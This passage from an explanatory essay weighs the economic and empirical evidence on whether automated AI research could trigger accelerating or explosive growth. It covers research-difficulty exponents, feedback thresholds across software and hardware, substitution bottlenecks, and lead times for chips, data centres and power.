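- For the sales, employment and market value of large companies, it is between 0.9 and 1.8.
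- For computer chips, it is 0.2.

The figure for chips is low despite the 18-fold increase in researchers because the number of researchers grew by only about 7% a year while chip density grew by about 35% a year, and 7/35 is 0.2. Each doubling of density made the next only about 15% harder, so chip research got harder mainly because density doubled so many times. A doubling of total factor productivity would make the next more than eight times as hard.

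If AI did all the research and had the same β as chips, p would be 1.8 and growth would be explosive. With the β of the whole economy, p would be −1.1 and progress would slow from the start. Both values of β come from the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, so that evidence doesn't settle the question.

The estimates are also uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a model with random shocks to the same American data and estimated r at 0.25. But productivity and research effort were so closely correlated (0.974) that the 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. The fit couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity.

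Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, go further and argue that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. According to Erdil and colleagues, Guzey and Rischel's group also argues that Bloom et al's findings change under other reasonable measures of research input, especially for Moore's law. This matters because the figure of 0.2 for chips has a large effect on some AI forecasts.

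### Estimates for software

Data on software are more relevant but much sparser. Erdil and colleagues had a detailed record for only one program, the chess engine Stockfish. They converted its gains in Elo points into equivalent savings in computation and measured research effort by the number of test games its developers ran. For each of the other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people who had published on it.

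| Field | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows contain 90% of the probability. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and it has the weakest basis. The solvers' rate of improvement comes from a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with Moore's law to get a doubling every two years.

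The ranges also depend on what the researchers assumed before they looked at the data. They started with a distribution for r that had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, then updated it using one observation per field. For linear programming, the median moved only to 1.08, so the estimate is little evidence of which side of 1 the true value is on.

The medians for λ in these four fields run from 1.3 to 2.1. A λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is the opposite of what duplicated effort would cause. Errors in λ and β can partly cancel in their ratio, but a model that needs such values may be the wrong one.

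Estimates of r for the chess engine Stockfish depend heavily on the method, even with good data. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the result of the full statistical fit. The simple calculation assumes steady growth, but Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. The statistical fit is the better method, and it puts r slightly below the threshold, though the margin of error extends above it.

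### Language models and the choice of inputs

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended these methods to language models. They first counted published papers, as earlier work had done, and got a central estimate above 1, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. They then tried a more direct measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025.

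Over that period, OpenAI's staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and its compute spending at 1.3. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so it roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds and staff one-third, because compute took up about two-thirds of research spending. With those weights, total research input grew at about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

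Changing the weights alone can move this estimate across the threshold, since r is 1.29 when staff are the only input counted and 0.85 when compute is the only one.

Both approaches omit research done elsewhere. Language models use methods from computer vision, for example, and OpenAI draws on academic work. Academia's staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so counting them would lower the growth rate of the inputs and raise r.

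Other errors would mean that the true value is lower than estimated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that all the estimates come from years in which compute grew rapidly. If larger experiments made some of the software discoveries possible, researchers could not have made as much progress with a fixed stock of chips.

The efficiency that matters in L = C × A is how many AI workers a laboratory can run on its chips, but existing estimates measure how much computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. According to the same paper, nobody knows how similar the returns are for the two kinds of efficiency.

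Ho and Whitfill also calculate what happens if experiments still need compute. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, AI labour has the remaining third. With the quantity of compute fixed, a singularity then requires r/3 > 1, or r > 3. All their estimates of r are below 3.

This adjustment affects the result far more than the choice between 0.83 and 1.25. With λ and β both equal to 1, the table above shows a thousandfold gain in under ten years. If AI labour has only a third of the weight, p falls to 1/3 and the same gain takes 212 years. The weights come from how a company divided its budget at one point in time, so they may not apply when labour becomes almost free.

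Every estimate so far also treats β as a constant. But the earlier version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that research on some cancers became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lets the difficulty of research depend on how advanced the AI is. In such a model, r can be above 1 today and fall below it later, or the reverse, and past data can't show at what point r will cross 1.

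This evidence doesn't justify assuming that software alone will produce explosive growth, or that it can't. The central estimates lie on both sides of 1, and the known biases point in both directions. Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of the same data will add little. They propose experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover.

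### When several kinds of research feed each other

An intelligence explosion would be harder to sustain with a fixed stock of chips, but AI could also help design better ones. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives probabilities based on judgement rather than estimated from data. It puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. The chance rises to about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and to about 80% for one in which AI also expands chip production.

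*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a mathematical condition for several loops at once. It uses a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the rest of technology. The last two match the results above for chips and the American economy.

Chip research alone is the easiest case to follow. Suppose AI does a share f of this research, in the sense that doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^f. If f is 20%, doubling AI labour raises research effort by a fifth of a doubling. Because β is 0.2, each doubling of research effort eventually produces five doublings in chip performance, so a fifth of a doubling in effort eventually doubles chip performance. Chips that are twice as good can run twice as much AI labour, and the cycle repeats.

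One doubling therefore leads to exactly one more. Above 20%, it leads to more than one, and growth is super-exponential. With software research in the loop too, the contributions add up:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Here f_S and f_H are the automated shares of software and hardware research. If both shares equal f, the left side is f/1 + f/0.2 = 6f, so the threshold is one-sixth, or about 17%.

Automation in the rest of the economy adds two more terms. AI that helps to produce goods raises output, and higher output pays for more chips. AI that improves technology in general also raises output, though with a β of 3.1 this contributes little. In a simple version of the calculation, in which ordinary capital earns a third of income, the four terms add up as follows:

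| Where AI automates a share f | Sum of the terms | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | f | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| All research and production | f + 5f + 0.48f + f ≈ 7.5f | 13% |

These thresholds look low because of the hardware term, which makes up five of the six units in the third row. If β for chips were 1 instead of 0.2, the last three thresholds would be 100%, 50% and 29%. Guzey and colleagues' doubts about the chip data therefore matter more here than any dispute about software.

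Crossing a threshold doesn't make growth fast either. If AI automates 21% of chip research and nothing else, p is only 1.01. With initial improvements of 35% a year, the singularity is then 286 years away. At 25% automation it is 57 years away, and at 100% it is less than four years away.

In this model, f measures how much research effort increases when AI labour increases, not the share of tasks that software has taken over. Engineers have used software to lay out and check chips for decades, and computers may have taken over a fifth of the tasks long ago, yet chip progress has not exploded. This may not count against the model, because doubling the number of computers that check a design might hardly speed up the next chip. But it makes f difficult to observe. A survey showing that AI writes 80% of a laboratory's code would not establish that f is 80%, or even 20%.

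### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and it produces a singularity within six years.

With a β of 1, software research is exactly at its threshold when AI does all of it. By itself, it would produce exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. The 5% in hardware adds 0.25 to the sum, and the 5% elsewhere adds about 0.07, for a total of 1.32.

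A rough version with only the software and hardware loops gives a similar date. Suppose software efficiency starts by tripling every year and chip performance grows by 35% a year. Better chips run more AI researchers, so software improves faster, and the larger AI workforce speeds up chip research. In this model, capability becomes infinite after about seven years. If output also grows and pays for more chips, the date comes sooner.

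The result still holds with Stockfish's lower software return, an r of 0.83 instead of 1, which gives a total of about 1.15. But Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for compute reduces software's contribution to about 0.32 and the total to 0.64, which is too low for a singularity. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but that speed is an additional assumption.

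The date also depends on there being no delays. In the rough version, software efficiency has risen more than ten-million-fold by year 5 and is doubling every month. By then, a 100-day training run would be too slow to keep up, as would any factory that needs years to start making a new chip. The six-year figure is best read as a sign of strong feedback in the model.

### Does a better designer make a proportionally better machine?

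Philosophers argued about the same exponents before anyone had estimated them. David Chalmers's 2010 essay *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This proportionality premise fills the gap in Good's argument. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the gains never shrink towards zero, and the 50th generation is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first.

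In support, Chalmers observes that small differences between designers can lead to very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing's brain was not very different from an average person's, but he helped invent the computer.

According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about his paper, Thorstad objects that Turing's example is a single point on the curve, from a time when computing was new and easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Turing may have been better at design without being more intelligent than his colleagues, in which case the example would show nothing about the effect of extra intelligence.

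The first objection is the same problem forecasters have with r, because the slope at one point doesn't determine the rest of the curve. But Chalmers needs the premise to hold only until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. That is still a long way, but it is a much weaker claim than one about endless growth.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) looks for evidence over a longer period. It asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much cognitive ability a mind gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. One of his main examples is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew from the size of a chimpanzee's to about three times that, with enormous gains in what they could do, though natural selection didn't become a better designer along the way. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, a designer of constant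 ability should have slowed down.

This is better evidence than one inventor, since it covers millions of years. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to improve brains. Much of human ability also comes from language and accumulated culture, which can make a modest change in the brain look like a huge one. The example gives some reason to doubt that β is very large for brains, but it can't be used to estimate β for software.

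Nick Bostrom's version, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is closest to the research equation. In it, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. According to the forum summary, he infers from hardware and software trends that systems double in ability every 18 months. If human effort was constant, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to ability. Once the system supplies the effort itself, ability grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is the p = 2 hyperbola.

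In the research equation, this is the case λ = 1 and β = 0. The assumption of constant effort is wrong for chips, where the number of researchers rose 18-fold, but correcting it only raises β to 0.2 and lowers p to 1.8. Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence never doubled every 18 months. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

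### Thorstad's case and the reply from economics

Thorstad argues more broadly that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. As an example of research becoming less productive, he cites drug development, where a billion dollars of spending, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity with each round of self-improvement compounds over many rounds.

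One commenter on the summary replies that research can accelerate even if it gets harder with every doubling of intelligence, as long as the research effort of AI systems grows faster than the difficulty (λ > β). The difficulty does compound, as Thorstad says, but so does the workforce. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, each doubling makes the next 15% harder and provides twice as many researchers. If β is above λ, Thorstad is right and progress slows.

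The same commenter argues that the best case for explosive growth doesn't need a theory of intelligence. If AI research keeps reducing the price of a year of research work, the total amount of that work can grow hyperbolically. This avoids Thorstad's objection about intelligence and design ability. But this growth would produce a vast amount of human-level labour, which is not the same as a mind orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours, the outcome Thorstad set out to dispute.

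The commenter also doubts that the claim is extraordinary, because Roodman's model shows hyperbolic growth over thousands of years of economic history. This history supports the reply less than it seems to, because growth stopped following the hyperbola when extra output stopped leading to extra people. The two sides disagree about whether machines can take over the role those people played.

Another commenter asks why the acceleration has to last, since a few days of it might be enough. Someone defending the paper replies that short-lived acceleration would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The comparison works only if the total gain is small. In the p = 1.2 case above, efficiency rises a thousandfold in just over five years. Even if the loop stopped there, each chip could run a thousand times as many artificial researchers,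 provided the experiments they need don't hold them up.

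## Tasks, data and experiments that do not speed up

Extra researchers add little if they all have to wait for the same experiment. Engineers have the same problem when they speed up one part of a computer. They describe it with Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share s of a job becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

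1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in a research project. If it does that part ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast, and if it does it a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if that part takes no time, the project goes only 10 times as fast, because the other 10% takes as long as before.

The law also applies to generation time. A 100-day round of AI improvement that includes 10 days of fixed-length experiments can shrink to 10 days but no further. By Ord's theorem, this minimum rules out a singularity, although a laboratory could still fit 36 rounds into a year.

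### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law assumes that the fast part can't do any of the slow part's work. In practice, inputs can often replace each other to some extent. A laboratory that is short of chips can have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In their standard formula, output Y depends on two inputs, X and Z:

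Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on X. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows, and Y approaches a ceiling that depends on Z. If σ is above 1, Y can grow without limit while Z stays the same. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes X^a · Z^(1−a), which also has no ceiling.

The table applies this to AI research, with equal weights on labour and compute. It shows how many times faster research goes when labour increases but compute doesn't.

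| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | no limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law with s at 50%. The second row, where ρ is −0.2, matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times as fast as now. That ceiling comes entirely from the formula, since no laboratory has ever multiplied its labour a thousandfold on the same chips. Even at that ceiling, a year would bring about 30 years' worth of progress at the present pace, less whatever the laboratory lost because research got harder.

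### Weak links in research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, extends the formula from two inputs to all the tasks in an economy. If σ is below 1, its models reach a singularity only when machines do every task. If people still have to do a fixed fraction of the tasks, their labour becomes the scarce input and growth doesn't explode.

When σ is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough to make output infinite in finite time. In one of the chapter's examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and β in the research equation is 0.5. This happens there if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%. Charles Jones has since noted that one step in the published proof was wrong and that Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.

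Even if machines do every task, they may be unable to improve at some of them. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 10^11 times as fast after the Second World War, while power plants improved only modestly and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. When σ is below 1, growth eventually depends on "what is essential but hard to improve".

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates what a research group with a fixed budget would gain from better AI. His main examples use a σ of 0.5, the value in Amdahl's law. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was close to 0.5. Machines of all kinds initially account for a third of the group's spending.

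| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Half the tasks that machines already do | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks that machines already do | 2.25 times |
| Those, plus a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times |
| Those, plus 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

Amdahl's law would give 1.5 for the second row, because two-thirds of the cost remains. Jones gets 2.25 because the group spends its savings on more human researchers. It can afford 1.5 times as many, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. By the same reasoning, if AI eliminated 90% of a project's cost, progress would be 100 times as fast instead of 10. This works only where money can speed up the remaining tasks. A group can hire more people, but it can't pay to make a two-year trial finish in a month.

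To speed up research tenfold, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it performs them. Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore not achieve a tenfold speedup in any field where most human research tasks can't be done on a computer. Jones expects potentially enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, but perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

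The estimate of σ behind these figures comes from differences between the people on research teams, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. The calculation also covers a single moment, so it leaves out the possibility that faster research produces AI that can take over more tasks.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include that feedback in a simulation of the American economy. They set σ at 0.3, so their bottlenecks are tighter than Amdahl's. If tasks that account for a share s of output become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

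(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were higher, at 0.75, unlimited cognitive labour would multiply output by 3.4.

These examples keep the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full simulation, automation produces more ideas, and more ideas lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds:

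- If machines improve as they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at steady growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

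The second version has a feedback exponent of about 2. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the simple power-law equation, with that exponent and the same initial growth, would reach infinity in 23 years, while the simulation takes about 40. They attribute the slow explosion to weak links, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of weak links, because weak links already lower the exponent in the simple equation and that equation only roughly approximates the simulation. If people must do 3% of tasks forever, there is no singularity, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

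The simulation depends on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, and no official statistics track this. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had taken them over, a measurement they call "heroic". They conclude that, in American business as a whole, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

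The 2060 date isn't a forecast either, because the fast version starts in 2020 with growth at twice its actual rate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives newer figures, in which the fast version reaches 13% growth by 2040. Jones sums up that growth could explode, "but slowly!" *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) replies that growth will be at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

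The simulation's assumption about the speed of automation is the right one to challenge. Both versions base that speed on the history of earlier machines, while people who expect an explosion think AI will soon learn new tasks much faster than those machines took them over. The simulation shows that an economy with weak links can take decades to explode even when the feedback is strong, but it can't be used to predict how fast automation will be.

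### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

When AI takes over a task, the people who did it can move to the tasks that remain. If σ is 0.5 and the tasks AI does no longer limit research output, halving the share of tasks that need people quadruples output. This is because each remaining task gets twice as many people, and half as many tasks limit output.

Aghion and colleagues show that automating a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year leads only to exponential growth, not an explosion. If AI takes over 5% of those tasks every year, research effort in this example grows by about 10% a year.

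Davidson and colleagues, whose simulation reached a singularity within six years, answer that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. For a singularity, automation has to speed up as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a model that can make "fast enough" precise. In it, a 1% improvement in technology does two things:

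- It raises the research that AI does per unit of compute by η%.
- It shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%.

With fixed numbers of chips and people, research effort then grows in the long run like A^m, where A is the level of technology and m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). Putting this into the research equation gives a singularity if λm is greater than β.

For example, if λ = 1, β = 0.8, η = 1 and σ = 0.5, then μ must be above 0.4, so each doubling of technology must eliminate at least 24% of the tasks that still need people. If each doubling eliminates only 20%, progress eventually slows down.

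This answers the weak-link argument only if AI keeps automating the same proportion of the tasks people still do, even as it reaches the hardest ones. A single essential task that always needs a person would violate that condition. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which a laboratory could still lack after automating all its human work.

### What spending on computers can reveal

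Charles Jones's favourite evidence for weak links is the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but that its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) looks at how much people spend on computing as it gets cheaper. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price of computing falls by 90% and the elasticity is 0.8, buyers use 6.3 times as much and spend 37% less. With an elasticity of 1.2, they use 16 times as much and spend 58% more.

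According to Quiggin, the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. If AI pushes the elasticity well above 1, AI could grow until it takes over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work alone, investors will lose most of what they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but thinks nobody can be sure.

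The share of spending that goes to computers can stay constant whether σ is 1 or the much lower 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. In their model, spending on the tasks machines already do falls as machines get cheaper, but automating new tasks adds spending, and the two effects can offset each other. In their main scenario, capital's share of income hardly changes even though growth accelerates. A constant share of spending on computers therefore wouldn't show that growth will stay steady.

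### Can more researchers replace computing power?

AI researchers rarely know in advance whether a new training method will work, so they train one model with it and one without, then compare the results. While chips are running these experiments, they can't run AI models that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats compute for experiments and compute for running models as separate possible bottlenecks.

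Extra labour can save some compute, because researchers can design experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models first and drop the weak ones early. People who doubt that software alone can produce an intelligence explosion reply that researchers eventually have to test the surviving ideas in runs that use a lot of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, and the size of this response gives σ.

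They did the calculation twice, first using compute as the input to research, and then using the number of experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models.

| Data | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier-size experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

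Negative values are impossible in the model, but most of the negative estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls by 90%, and a company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher. Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, so the hundredfold increase in compute per researcher implies a σ of about 1.5. Now suppose the company's largest models have also become 100 times as big. Each full-size experiment then costs 10 times as much, and the company runs the same number per researcher as before. Experiments have become five times as expensive relative to wages, but the company hasn't replaced any with labour, so σ is zero.

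The right version depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If they can, raw compute is the better measure, and an explosion driven by software alone is plausible. If they can't, Whitfill and Wu show that such an explosion requires a negative β. A negative β would make progress explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

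The data can't distinguish between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company in every year. The second column of the table therefore comes from data in which the key input never varies, and they acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

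The first column is also less secure than it looks. They describe the results in the last row as qualitatively similar to the others, but 0.89 is below 1, while the other values are above it. At 0.89, even unlimited AI labour would reach a ceiling, though possibly a distant one.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this raises the ceiling but does not remove it. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

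Some of the most important ideas in AI are hard to test this way. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast discussion between James Tillman and Tom Davidson, gives two examples of designs that pay off only at large scale. One is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The other is the mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of a model's subnetworks.

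Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error is C^(−0.10) under an old method and 2C^(−0.15) under a new one, where C is the training compute. At 1,000 units of compute, the new method's error is 42% higher. The two errors are equal at about a million units, and at a billion the new method's error is 29% lower. A researcher who compared the methods only at 1,000 units would reject the one that works better at large scale.

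Several small tests would do better. The new method's error is twice the old one's at 1 unit but only 1.42 times at 1,000, so a researcher could see the gap closing and estimate the size at which the new method would overtake the old one. This fails if the benefit doesn't appear below some size, or if the results are too noisy to reveal the trend.

This problem would be worse for automated researchers. If a laboratory replaces 1,000 people with a million AI researchers and keeps the same chips for experiments, each researcher has a thousandth of the compute that a person had. They could pool their shares to run a few large tests, but most would then be waiting for results. How much this would slow progress depends on how many valuable ideas can't be recognized as valuable in small experiments. AI companies have records that could show how many such ideas there are, and Tillman and Davidson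 discuss the case for making such data public.

### Practice, data and slow feedback

Experiments in AI research also need a way to score the result. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answers but hard for much other work. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum post, argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, because most tasks take practice to do well and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples, nor do simulations if the AI researchers who build them can't yet tell good work from bad.

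Simulated practice has worked very well where fixed rules define success. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. No fixed rules can score a business negotiation or a morning in a kindergarten classroom.

Davidson gives the opposing case in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He looked for strong bottlenecks and concluded that they would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. He considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Transformer reports that optimists such as Davidson expect AI to quickly learn to get by with less data, because humans show that this is possible.

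Human learning is good evidence that AI doesn't need millions of examples, but weaker evidence that it can do without practice, since surgeons still train for years. AI systems can share what they learn, however, so 10,000 copies of a system that each spend a month in a job collect 833 years of experience between them. They still can't get the results of a five-year drug trial any sooner than people can, so the data objection is strongest for work where it takes years to find out whether a decision was right.

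A shortage of such data might not affect the improvement loop. AI could keep getting better at AI research, where a computer can grade many results within days, while remaining mediocre at jobs it has never practised. In the podcast, Davidson argues that neither data bottlenecks nor this gap between the laboratory and the real world would stop an explosion.

Tillman is sceptical of an estimate that extends Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more data, to an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. Such a brain would need little computation for each thought but an enormous amount of experience, which would not help if experience is the scarce input.

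Feedback is slower when the loop includes hardware. The economist Alex Oettl points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) that almost every stage of software innovation, including testing, takes place on a computer. In drug discovery and chip design, testing requires physical processes. Chip research supplied five-sixths of the combined feedback from software and hardware in Davidson and colleagues' calculation, so most of that feedback depends on factories and physical tests.

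## How fast chips, power and factories can be built

A better chip adds nothing to AI research until someone has manufactured it, installed it and found the electricity to run it.

### From a chip design to a working server

Engineers typically spend two or three years designing an AI chip. A factory then spends three or four months building its circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. In the next step, called advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor next to stacks of fast memory. Memory matters a great deal for running AI models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that also counts memory and communication between chips.

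A company that wants more chips than existing factories can make has to wait for someone to expand one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a major upgrade takes two years, partly because the manufacturing equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate for new factories, along with American figures for data centres, electrical equipment and transmission lines from Quartz (2026), and for grid connections from Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*.

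| Step | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 2–3 years | Engineering and simulation |
| Processing a wafer | 3–4 months | Chemistry and machine time |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Permits, construction, equipment, tuning |
| Large data centre | 1.5–3 years | Construction |
| Large transformer | about 2.5 years | Manufacturers' backlog |
| Gas turbine | up to 7 years | Manufacturers' backlog |
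| Grid connection | 4 years or more | Studies, permission, upgrades |
| Transmission line | 5–10 years | Planning and permission |

Many of these steps can overlap. For example, a developer can order transformers before construction starts. The opening date then depends on the slowest step, which for large sites is now often the power supply. In 2022 a grid connection took 12 to 18 months. Some large customers of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, have waited more than eight years, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*.

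### Which delays could better AI shorten?

Chip design is the easiest step to speed up, because most of it happens on computers. Wafer processing is much harder to speed up, because each layer needs its own physical treatment before the next can go on top. AI could still help by scheduling the machines better and reducing the number of faulty chips.

Backlogs also cause delays. If manufacturers finish 100 transformers a year and have orders for 250, a new customer waits two and a half years, even if each transformer takes only a few months to make. A better design doesn't by itself shorten the wait, though it could help if it used parts that are easier to get. Otherwise, someone has to build more factories, or the customer has to pay to move up the queue.

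AI could write a permit application overnight, but officials, courts and neighbours would still need time to deal with it. Developers can avoid some of this delay by generating their own electricity. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2026 that many American projects were planning on-site gas power because grid connections were slow, according to Quartz. These projects then have to wait for turbines, and some have turned to refurbished jet engines.

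People disagree about how much these delays hold back construction. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a vendor's blog post, cites a projection by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 will be late. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis replies that almost all the capacity behind such figures belongs to speculative projects that hadn't started construction, often with no financing or equipment orders. This is a good objection to the percentage, but the wait for transformers is just as long. Experienced developers can still build quickly. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and xAI finished its Colossus site in 122 days.

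### Does a longer wait mean slower growth?

A long lead time delays growth but doesn't necessarily slow it if customers order far enough ahead. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis argues that they won't, because investors want to see what the last expansion earned before they pay for one ten times as large. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, its compute would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the analysis projects about 2035 instead.

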